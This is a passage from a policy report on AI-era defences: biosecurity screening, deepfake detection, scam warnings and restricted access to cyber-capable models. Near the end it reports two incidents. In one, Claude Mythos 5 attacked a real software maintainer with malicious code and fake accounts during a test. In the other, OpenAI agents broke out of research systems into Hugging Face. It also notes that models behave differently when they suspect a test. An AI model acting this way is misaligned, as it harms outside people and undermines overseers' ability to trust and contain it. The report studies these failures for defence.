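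Edward You, who worked on the 2010 US screening guidance on behalf of the FBI, is more concerned about what screening leaves out. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that the guidance had to address both what people were ordering and their intent, but did much less about intent. If he were starting again, he would include experts in logistics and in relations between customers and suppliers. He also thinks AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses.

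AI could help identify buyers who intend harm by looking for suspicious patterns across many purchases, as AI companies already do across many requests. Almost everyone who buys laboratory supplies is harmless, so even an accurate system would flag many more innocent customers than dangerous ones. It would also need data that competing suppliers don't normally share. Researchers could first test the system on past orders with a few invented suspicious customers added, and count how many innocent customers it flagged for each invented one it found.

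Monrad and colleagues want to extend controls on materials beyond DNA to live pathogens, and also to cover contract and automated laboratories. They warn that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, and say they would give synthesis screening a lower priority if it became much less reliable. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

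*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers prevention, detection, tracing an attack to its source, response and resilience. Its strategy centres on recovery, because an attack becomes less attractive if the target can contain it and recover quickly. This could deter a government that weighs gains and losses. It would probably have less effect on someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and would accept a small chance of success, although good defences would still save lives after such an attack.

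General defences have the strongest case for large, long-term spending because that case doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a severe natural pandemic and a 0.2% chance of an equally severe deliberate one. A measure that halves the deaths in either would get about 91% of its expected benefit from natural pandemics, so it could be worth paying for even if AI added nothing to the threat. If AI made a deliberate pandemic ten times as likely, the expected benefit would almost double.

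These defences also take years to build, while screening can improve sooner and at much lower cost. It makes sense to finish the work on screening first, particularly where few people are doing it. Securing benchtop synthesisers is part of Sentinel Bio's plan for 2030, yet Monrad and colleagues don't know of anyone working on it full-time.

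## Countering scams, impersonation and abusive images

Scammers can succeed without a laboratory or a software flaw if they convince someone that a cloned voice belongs to a relative, or that a famous person recommends an investment. They used fake videos of the governor of the Bank of Italy to do this in 2026, according to *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026). Defenders can try to detect fakes, or they can make it harder for scammers to take money even with a perfect fake.

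### Looking for signs of generation

A fake-media detector is a classifier trained on real and generated files. It picks up small differences between them, such as odd textures or movements that don't match from one frame to the next. Researchers usually score a detector by how often it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real file. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

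*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine research detectors on fully generated videos of one person speaking. The videos came from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, but the detectors had been trained on an older collection of altered faces. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their own company's detector, BitMind, on fakes shared online in 2024.

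| Test material | Detectors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Face swaps and animated faces | Nine research detectors | 76–94% |
| Videos from recent generators | The same nine | 44–70% |
| Images in use in 2024 | Best open-source / best other commercial / BitMind | 56% / 90% / 92% |
| Videos in use in 2024 | Best open-source / best other commercial / BitMind | 63% / 79% / 82% |

BitMind's detector has the best results here, but it dates from April 2026 and was tested on fakes from 2024, whereas scammers can use this year's generators. Despite its score, it caught only 24% of fake videos when Miyachi and Uys set it to flag 1% of real ones. If one video in a hundred were fake, it would catch 24 of the 100 fakes in every 10,000 videos and wrongly flag 99 real ones. A platform could send the flagged videos to a reviewer, but it shouldn't delete them automatically.

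Other tests show the same drop outside the laboratory. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey, lists a detector that scored about 99% on controlled collections and 80 to 81% on fakes from the web. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found that paid tools did better than free ones on real political fakes, but all of them struggled, especially with video. One likely reason for the drop is that detectors learn shortcuts. If the fakes in a collection happen to be more compressed than the real files, a detector can score well by measuring compression.

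Training a detector on newer fakes sometimes helps. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best of their nine detectors on videos from a single recent generator, and its average score rose from 76% to 82% on the videos they used for this comparison. Retraining on videos from a second generator made almost no difference, and using videos from a third lowered the score to 72%. Researchers don't yet know how to predict which fakes will make a detector better at spotting those from other generators. Until they do, detectors will need frequent retraining and new tests.

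People also find the new videos difficult. In 232 sessions with short, silent clips, volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and mistook 24% of the real videos for fakes, so they could partly tell the two apart. Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6% near chance, which is a little harsh. The volunteers caught 25% of the fakes that one generator made from still photographs, while three detectors scored 80 to 84% on those. With another generator, the volunteers caught 77% and the best detector scored 67%. The volunteers' and detectors' scores aren't directly comparable, but people and software seem to detect different things, so a reviewer who sees the detector's result may do better than either alone.

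### Watermarks and signed records

Provenance is a record of where a file came from. One kind is a watermark, a hidden pattern that a generator adds to everything it makes. Suppose a generator makes each of 200 small regions of a picture very slightly lighter or darker, following a secret key. An ordinary picture would match the key in about 100 regions by chance. A picture that matches in 140 almost certainly came from the generator, because fewer than one in ten million ordinary pictures would match that well. Compression, cropping or deliberate tampering weakens the pattern. If only 110 regions still match, the result is weak evidence, because about 9% of ordinary pictures would match at least that well.

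A camera can instead attach a signed record to each photo. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the whole file and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. C2PA, the main standard for these records, also lets editing software add signed entries that list each change. A valid signature shows which device or program signed the file, but not that the scene was real, because someone could photograph a screen.

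Missing provenance doesn't prove that a file is fake. Most genuine photographs have no signed record, either because the camera never made one or because a website or messaging app removed it. Suppose 1% of pictures are fake, and that 99% of the fakes and 95% of the genuine pictures have no record. The chance that a picture without a record is fake is then 1.04%, barely higher than for any other picture chosen at random. If nearly every camera and website adopted the standard, so that only 10% of genuine pictures lacked a record, the chance would rise to 9%. Treating all pictures without a record as fake would still be wrong about most of them, and would let people caught on camera dismiss real evidence.

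Provenance is therefore more useful for confirming that a file is genuine, and it becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. They compare watermarks to fingerprints, which are useful even though criminals can avoid leaving them, and they consider standardisation and integration into applications the largest barrier.

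### Checking the payment

Suppose an employee gets a video call in which the company's director asks for an urgent transfer. The employee can hang up and call the director on the number in the company directory. This check works however good the fake is, because the attacker would also have to control the director's phone. The employee has to choose the second channel, because an attacker who has sent a false email can follow it with a false call.

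Anthropic describes a case with that combination. Someone broke into a bank customer's email account and made spoofed phone calls, and Claude Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic doesn't explain what the model noticed, and we can't tell from one success how many genuine transfers such a system would delay.

Phones can check some calls automatically. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* describes a feature for calls that appear to come from a bank. The phone checks with the bank's official app that the bank is calling, without analysing the voice. This only protects customers of participating banks who have installed the app. Another Android feature warns people who open a banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller, and gives them the option to end the call. Google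 tested this second feature with three UK banks, according to its *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025*. Android Authority's *Android's in-call scam protection goes live in the US* (2025) reports Google's claim that the test had helped thousands of users.

Banks also look for unusual transfers, such as a large payment to a new recipient. The best public figures come from five South Korean banks and appear in The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026). The article doesn't report how much of the work AI does.

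| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions flagged | 796,000 | 1,110,000 |
| Transactions the banks acted on | 125,000 | 157,000 |
| Confirmed fraud | 4,343 | 8,760 |
| Actions for each confirmed fraud | 29 | 18 |

Most of the 2025 interventions didn't lead to a confirmed fraud, but they could still have been worthwhile. If each one cost $10 in staff and customer time, the interventions would have cost about $180 per confirmed fraud, far less than many victims lose. The banks also seem to have become more accurate, though a rise in fraud would also lower the number of interventions per confirmed fraud.

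A bank can instead warn the customer and let them decide. Customers of the Australian bank NAB abandoned more than $195 million of payments after warnings in the six months to March 2025, according to a bank executive quoted by BioCatch, a fraud-detection company. NAB also stopped or recovered over $48 million of scam payments. The $195 million is an upper limit on what the warnings saved, because some customers may have dropped a genuine purchase or paid the scammer another way. In an earlier period, customers abandoned 12% of payments after a warning, according to Finextra's *NAB’s scam alerts prompt customers to stop $270 million in payments*. The other 88% could include victims who ignored the warning and people making ordinary payments.

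### Warnings during a call

A warning may be more persuasive before the victim has agreed to pay. The South Korean operator LG Uplus has an app that turns a call into text and uses a small language model to check the text for signs of a scam. A separate model checks the audio for a synthetic voice. LG Uplus trained the scam detector on data from real crimes, after removing personal details. The audio never leaves the phone, which protects the privacy of both people on the call.

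GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025) reports 95% accuracy and about 5,500 detections a month, but no false alarm rate. The rival operator KT reported 90.3% accuracy on 1,528 suspicious calls that it could check, according to Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones*. If this means 90.3% of those warnings were correct, about 150 were wrong. KT admitted to false alarms on ordinary calls about bills and payments but didn't say how common they were. The newest version of KT's detector also analyses the caller's voice and manner of speaking, according to Edaily's *말투·목소리까지 분석해 보이스피싱 잡는다”…KT, AI 탐지 3.0 출시* (2026).

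The base-rate problem applies here too, because nearly all calls are genuine. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), small models trained on scam conversations had a false positive rate of 2%, compared with an average of 24% for commercial models without that training. If someone receives 500 genuine calls for every scam call, the small models would produce 10 false alarms for each scam and the commercial models would produce 120. Most people would probably start ignoring the alarms long before the scam call came.

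*SCRIPTMIND* also tested warnings on people. During a simulated scam, one group got no warning, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third got repeated predictions of what the scammer would say next. The third group stayed the most suspicious. A correct prediction gives listeners evidence they can check, which may be why the predictions worked better than the single warning. But the participants knew in advance that the call might be a scam, so the result may not hold for someone who believes their bank is calling.

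Warnings also have to come early enough to help. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) found that a model could make useful predictions before a call ended. The study used scripted conversations with synthetic speech, and didn't measure how long the model took to detect fraud after the fraudulent part began. It recommends having a person or a set policy review the predictions instead of blocking calls automatically.

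AI companies' safeguards can block scam detection. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) tested models on 100 Turkish calls and found that they often refused to process recordings with threats, swearing or people posing as police, which are typical of real scams. Transcripts worked better than audio, and correcting them by hand made almost no difference. A simple remedy may therefore be to transcribe calls automatically first.

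The hardest scam call to catch is a single call from a plausible number, in the voice of someone the victim knows. RCR Wireless' *Can AI help stop “Wangiri” and voice spoofing?* (2026) explains that such a call lacks the statistical signs of a mass campaign. Families can still check who is calling by agreeing on a secret question beforehand, or by calling the relative back.

In South Korea, AI has blocked about 500 million malicious texts and 12 million spam calls, according to Edaily's *악성문자 5억건·스팸전화 1200만건…AI가 미리 막았다* (2026). Counts from systems that block mass campaigns are large, but they measure activity rather than harm prevented, since sending another text costs almost nothing and most recipients would have ignored it anyway.

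In Australia, the company Apate.ai diverts suspected scam calls to AI bots that keep the caller talking. GSMA's *AI-Powered Scam Detection, Diversion and Real-Time Threat Intelligence* (2025) credits it with diverting more than 280,000 calls, wasting over 100 days of scammers' time and preventing $7.6 million in losses, or about 31 seconds and $27 a call. The $27 is based on a government agency's method for estimating losses, because nobody observed what the victims would have paid. Half a minute is little time for a scammer to lose, so most of the benefit probably comes from the call not reaching a victim.

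### Proving that an account belongs to a person

AI makes it easy to run thousands of accounts that appear to belong to different people. Proof of personhood would limit this by giving each person one credential. An issuer first checks that the applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, for example by using an identity document or, as the World project does, an iris scan. When the person opens an account on a website, their phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The website receives a code that is the same each time for that person on that site but different on every other site. The site can therefore refuse a second account, but two websites can't compare codes to track someone across both.

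The cryptography protects privacy only after enrolment. The issuer may still hold documents or biometric data, and people can't change their irises if the scans leak. A government could also order an issuer to change the system so that it reveals who owns an account, which would be especially dangerous for dissidents and whistleblowers.

Including everyone is just as difficult. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and others can't use a smartphone or an iris scanner. Checking for duplicates also produces more false matches as more people enroll. If each comparison has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, and 100 million people have enrolled, about 10% of new applicants will match somebody by mistake. If many websites required the credential, these applicants would be shut out of much of the internet until someone corrected the error.

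Proof of personhood has limited benefit against scams, because many scammers are real people. OpenAI recently banned accounts belonging to a large operation in Cambodia, after a tip from WhatsApp. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes signs that some of the operation's workers were victims of trafficking. An operation like that could use its workers' credentials or buy other people's. Proof of personhood also can't expose a cloned voice, because the victim needs to know which person is calling.

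The proposal makes more sense for online polls and other uses that depend on counting people, or for limiting how many strangers one person can message. Websites could accept credentials from several issuers and leave ordinary use open to everyone. Before websites require credentials more widely, researchers should measure how many people each method wrongly rejects and how cheaply a scammer can buy a credential.

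### Sexual images of real people

Defenders have to stop people from making fake sexual images of others, or stop the images from spreading. Proving that such an image is fake does little for the pupil it depicts once classmates have shared it, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone believing the image is real.

Developers can start with the training data. Common datasets have contained illegal material, and Bengio and colleagues want developers to share filters for child sexual abuse images, since no developer benefits from keeping such images. Removing them may not be enough, because a generator can still produce abusive images by combining what it learned from separate, lawful pictures. Leaving out all sexual images gives stronger protection but makes the model somewhat less useful for medicine and art. Developers can also add classifiers or use unlearning to remove a finished model's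 ability to undress people in images. However, users of open-weight models can undo both, and the makers of "nudify" apps don't want to add safeguards.

Platforms can recognise a known image by its perceptual hash, a code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Once one platform has identified an abusive image, it can share the hash so that others can block copies without being sent the original. A newly generated image isn't on any list, so platforms need classifiers to detect it. Every sexual image of a child is abusive, although software can misjudge age. Whether a sexual image of an adult is abusive depends on consent, which the picture doesn't show. Missing permission checks in software are similarly hard to detect, because the code doesn't show who should have access.

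The person in the picture therefore usually has to report it. The free service StopNCII lets adults create a hash of an image on their own device and send only the hash to participating platforms. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither measure reaches every website or private message, and someone can generate a new image that doesn't match the old hash. App stores, advertisers and payment companies can reduce the supply of these images by refusing to do business with nudify apps.

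In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues judge the science in this area "comparatively mature". They think the main constraints are a lack of standardisation, limited adoption and safeguards that are too easy to remove. A hypothetical example shows why adoption matters. If matching software recognises 95% of known abusive images, but the platforms that use it carry only 40% of the sharing of those images, it stops 38% of that sharing. Raising its accuracy to 99% would increase this to about 40%, while doubling its coverage would increase it to 76%.

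How to build safeguards that survive retraining is still an open scientific question. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent rise in abusive images to open models, and note that nobody yet understands which abilities data filtering can durably keep out of a model. Researchers can't lawfully test this with real images of child abuse, but they could use a harmless substitute, leaving one kind of ordinary object out of an image generator's training data and measuring how much retraining it takes before the generator can draw that object well.

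## Putting capable tools in defenders' hands first

A stronger model helps attackers as well as defenders, so an AI company may choose restricted access, giving the model only to vetted users, usually defenders. These users can then find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. They estimate that open-weight models lag by about eight months, within the 3-to-12-month range given earlier. In June, Anthropic similarly forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models like Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards.

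If the eight-month estimate is right, the head start from Mythos Preview's launch on 7 April ended in early December. An organisation that joined at the launch could use all of it. One that joined on 2 June had about six months left, and one that joined on 6 October, when Anthropic opened its strongest models to many more defenders, had about two. Newer models give their users a new head start, but only for what older models couldn't do.

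Restricted access has drawbacks even when it works. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that it delays the benefits of a new model for everyone without access and makes it hard for outsiders to check the developer's claims about it.

### Promote, manage or deny

Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term "differential access" in a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The term means shaping who can use AI's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. IAPS sets out three ways to do this.

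If a model adds little danger, its developer can promote access by releasing it widely, perhaps with open weights, and encouraging defenders to adopt it through subsidies or early versions. For riskier models, the developer can manage access by sorting users into tiers and giving the most trusted the fewest restrictions. For the most dangerous models, it can deny access by default and admit only a handful of defenders. In an extreme version, a government would run the model itself to test other organisations' defences, then send them a report on their weaknesses without giving them access to the model.

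The choice depends first on what the model can do. IAPS suggests rating the model by its highest score on a scale from AISI, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-funded state). A model that scores 2 on most tasks but 5 on writing exploits counts as a 5. The developer then considers how safely each defender could use the model and how many people depend on that defender. A company that makes an operating system does well on both. A water utility is a harder case because a whole city depends on it, but it may have nobody who can run the model or protect it from theft.

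Each additional account also gives attackers another way in. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker use its access. The chance of at least one such breach in a year is then about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. A company can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, so one breach needn't be a disaster. But a large programme needs either tighter account security or less powerful permissions for each user than a small one does.

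Withholding a capable model from everyone is also risky, because a state could build its own or steal one and use it against defenders who had never worked with anything similar.

### What the programmes offer

Twelve organisations, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, launched Project Glasswing in April. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

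OpenAI set out to reach more people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches in April. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the Trusted Access for Cyber programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Only the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's main model with fewer restrictions on security work.

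Both companies have since moved to tiered access. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest one. The table shows what each programme offered by late 2026, with Glasswing as it was before the change.

| Programme | Who can join | What they receive | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
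| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations that Anthropic selected | Mythos Preview and later Mythos 5 | Anthropic's security requirements |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Fewer blocks on investigating intrusions, analysing malware and confirming flaws | Proof of identity, secure login |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Fewer blocks on authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Evidence of past security work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
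| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Fewer blocks on authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals from some general models | Proof of identity; individuals need a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals from the newest general models, and access to specialised security models | Stronger verification; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

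The contrast between the companies has partly reversed since April. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model, with relaxed safeguards. According to OpenAI, a researcher with Daybreak Blue still gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest general model. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers exploit writing and penetration testing.

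Approving a user often changes which requests a model will accept more than it changes the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a flaw that was already public. GPT-5.5 refused by default to write an exploit for the flaw. It wrote one for a verified defender, along with a practice server to test it on, but wouldn't run it against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do that, although OpenAI hadn't trained it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

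An identity check shows who the tester is, but not whether the website's owner agreed to the test. The companies rely largely on testers' promises that the owner did. For example, Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that somebody with authority over a system approves each test in advance. Developers could require stronger proof by having the owner place a code on the target system, as many services already do to check who controls a website. The software around the model could then refuse any target without a code.

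Both companies also monitor use after approval. Anthropic keeps records of most participants' traffic, though some organisations are exempt, and has people review what its automatic systems flag. Some uses, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain prohibited in every tier. OpenAI's safeguards for approved users were still meant to block password theft and attacks on other people's systems.

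Account security is getting stricter because anyone who stole an approved account would gain its permissions. In a case Anthropic reported in September, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Anthropic now requires members to replace such keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December Defense Access won't accept long-lived keys at all.

A company can also give defenders the model's results instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the user only a finished patch or an alert. The user can't ask for an exploit, because the product doesn't take free-form requests. This is safest when the result is a patch. A list of unpatched flaws in open-source code would also interest an attacker, so a product that supplies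 one still has to check who is asking and why.

### Who gets chosen, and who does the choosing

Restricting access favours the firms that get it first. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first Glasswing group consisted mostly of large US companies. A security firm with early access could build products that its competitors can't match, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) suggests watching for this. Some governments also had to wait longer than others. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that AISI got Mythos Preview early enough to publish an evaluation in April, while the European Union received an offer only later, after talks. By then, OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its own security model.

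Anthropic answers that the chosen firms protect many others. It estimates that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good answer for shared software, since everyone who installs a Firefox update benefits from Mozilla's access. But the chosen firms' access doesn't help a regional bank with flaws in code that only the bank uses, or a security firm that loses customers to a rival with a better model.

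The companies also decide who counts as a defender, and they have a commercial interest in that decision. After the credits ran out, Glasswing members were to pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it produced. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

OpenAI replied to this objection in April, writing that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants clear criteria and automatic identity checks in place of case-by-case decisions. Its current rules only partly achieve this, because OpenAI still reviews applications and judges how much each applicant could strengthen security more broadly.

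Anthropic's rules for testing firms are more concrete. A firm can qualify with a recent credit for discovering a CVE, for example, or with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm that has neither needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old, among other evidence. Such rules leave less room for favouritism, but they exclude a talented team that has just started a company. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but only to the company that rejected them.

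An outside body could take over some of these decisions. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent organisation might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the US government should lead, because they consider both companies' programmes important but too limited in scope. Government leadership would make the decisions more accountable to American voters, but it would do less for defenders in other countries, such as a hospital in Brazil. A government might also prefer to keep some flaws secret so its own spies can use them. A simpler first step would be for the companies to publish how many applicants they turn down, from which countries and for what reasons.

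### When access disappears

Defenders who depend on a model can suddenly lose access to it. When the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June, the order also covered Mythos 5, the version for vetted defenders, and Anthropic suspended both. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that such a broad restriction could slow patching and divide security teams, many of which include non-US citizens.

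Defenders in critical sectors got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5, according to Baran in Cyber Security News. That sequence makes sense if the aim is to preserve defenders' head start. But they could lose access again, because the same government could issue another order, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The power to withdraw access also makes restricted access safer than releasing open weights, because a company can cut off a defender who turns out to be a criminal. The same power means that legitimate defenders can lose access too. They can reduce the damage by preparing a second model from another company, and by using the strongest one mainly for work with lasting results. For example, a patch keeps working after defenders lose access to the model that wrote it, while an automatic system for responding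 to intrusions may stop working.

### Organisations that lag

Many organisations couldn't make much use of a head start. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year.

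These firms have often escaped attack because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. Suppose a break-in takes $5,000 of expert labour, succeeds one time in twenty and earns $50,000 when it does. The attacker earns $2,500 per attempt on average, which is only half the cost. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's Zero Energy test was $168. If an AI agent could do the break-in for that much, the same odds would bring an average profit of more than $2,300, and the firm would become a worthwhile target without having changed anything.

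Firms may not respond until they have been attacked. *Uplifted Attackers* finds that they tend to raise their security spending sharply after an attack, and rarely have to pay for the harm a breach does to their customers. One objection is that criminals hold back from some attacks to avoid provoking governments. The paper replies that cheap attacks will bring in more criminals, who can't easily agree to hold back, and that AI will make them harder to identify.

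The paper's account of Equifax, a US credit agency, shows what kind of help these organisations need. In March 2017 a patch came out for a flaw in software that Equifax used, and the US government alerted the company. Staff began patching at once but missed an old system. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to keep an accurate inventory of its systems and automate its patching, but it had done neither. An agent that listed every machine and the software on it might have prevented the breach. A model that finds new flaws would not have helped, because Equifax already knew about this one.

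Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to supplement access to models by deciding which defenders need help first, turning models into tools that a hospital or utility can run, and sending engineers to install them. They cite a US health research programme that is spending more than $40 million on automatic patching for hospitals, including realistic copies of hospital systems to test it on. Another way to reach many small organisations at once is through the companies that already manage their security.

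AI companies have started to pay for some of this. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, and says it wants defenders to use it within six months. Its priorities include water and electricity suppliers, local governments and community banks. When OpenAI announced this in September, it had already approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak. Days earlier, more than 150 organisations had backed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which urges governments to speed up trusted access and fund services that can't afford to defend themselves. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes a programme of credits and weekly training for American state and local governments, which uses Anthropic's public models.

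OpenAI hasn't said how much of the $1 billion will pay for people. At $250,000 a year each, 1% of it could pay for 80 engineers for the six months. A visiting engineer might help a small utility more than credits it has no time to use. A trial could test this by giving some utilities credits alone and others the same credits plus a visiting engineer, then comparing how many serious flaws each group had fixed after three months.

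The entry rules also make access harder for organisations that lag behind. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, and 60% of British businesses don't have two-factor authentication. Relaxing the rule would be a mistake, because attackers would look for badly protected accounts. These businesses are better off with products that return finished patches and with outside firms that do the work for them.

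### Studying attacks in order to stop them

Security teams have long hired people to break into their own systems. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders now need AI agents that can do the same. Attackers with cheap agents can try thousands of targets, so defenders have to predict which flaws those agents will exploit. Human testers can't do this at the same scale.

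Zhuo and colleagues argue that developers can't keep attack skills away from criminals, so defenders should master these skills in controlled settings before attackers do. Data filtering, refusals and classifiers all have the weaknesses described earlier, and access controls no longer help once a model leaks or someone else builds an equivalent.

They propose three kinds of work. The first is to build tests that cover a whole attack, since most existing tests left out steps such as combining several exploits. (AISI's Zero Energy test has since covered a full intrusion.) The second is to train agents specifically to find flaws in real software. The third is to keep these agents inside audited cyber ranges, which are isolated practice networks, and use what they learn to build agents that only defend.

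This research could spread the skills it studies. Attackers could use a test that automatically recognises successful attacks to train their own agents, which could try repeatedly and learn from whatever the test counts as success. The agents trained for the research would also be valuable to steal. The case for building them assumes that access controls fail, yet the plan for keeping them safe assumes that access controls work. These assumptions are in tension but can both hold, because a few copies in a guarded laboratory are easier to protect than a public service with millions of users. But the laboratory would need much better security than most universities have.

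An agent that "only defends" may not exist for dual-use tasks such as finding flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest favouring abilities that help defenders more, such as writing patches, keeping inventories of machines and connecting related alerts. Agents with these abilities would need some knowledge of attacks, but much of it is already in public records of past break-ins.

It makes sense to hold training to a stricter standard than measurement. Testing existing models adds little to an attacker's abilities, and defenders need the results to plan. Training a new agent to attack may create a new ability, so researchers should have to show that it offers a benefit measurement can't. For instance, they could have the agent predict which newly published flaws criminals will exploit in the next three months, and compare its record with an ordinary model's. If the attack-trained agent predicts no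 better, there is little reason to build it. Researchers can also publish results while sharing the tests only with vetted groups, as Wittmann and colleagues did with their work on DNA screening.

### Tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, models under test acted against real outside targets in two incidents. The first happened in a test by AISI, which describes it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. AISI says no harm resulted.

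AISI then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unconnected person, even though, when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much better they would behave outside a test. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

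In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman describes the second incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke through the company's research systems and then into the systems that run Hugging Face, a service that hosts AI models and data. The agents combined previously unknown flaws with passwords and other credentials that had leaked online. Brockman concedes that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. As a result, OpenAI is tightening its safety requirements and designing its systems so that several independent protections would have to fail before a catastrophe could happen.

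Both sides of the dispute over offensive research can cite these incidents. They gave defenders an early look at what criminals may soon be able to do, and Brockman reports that many organisations now see an urgent need to improve their security. They also show that a practice network can fail to contain the agents inside it. Cutting off the internet would have prevented what happened in AISI's test, but it may not be enough to contain agents that can break through the barrier itself. Before anyone trains stronger attack agents in audited ranges, auditors should test whether the best available model can escape, using a network where the only thing beyond the first barrier is a second one.

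## Testing whether a defence reduced harm

It is hard to tell whether early access for defenders prevents attacks, because most published figures measure something other than harm.

### Four measures

A claim that a defence "works" may refer to any of four things, each of which can mislead in its own way.

| Measure | Example for software | Example for scam calls | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
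| Ability in a test | Share of planted flaws a model finds | Share of recorded scams a detector recognises | Nobody may use the tool |
| Use | Organisations with access, money spent | Phones with the detector switched on | The tool may be poor, or people may ignore it |
| Output | Flaws found, patches written, accounts banned | Calls blocked | Attackers may not have needed those flaws, accounts or calls |
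| Harm | Break-ins, lost service, stolen money | Victims' losses | Victims may not report it |

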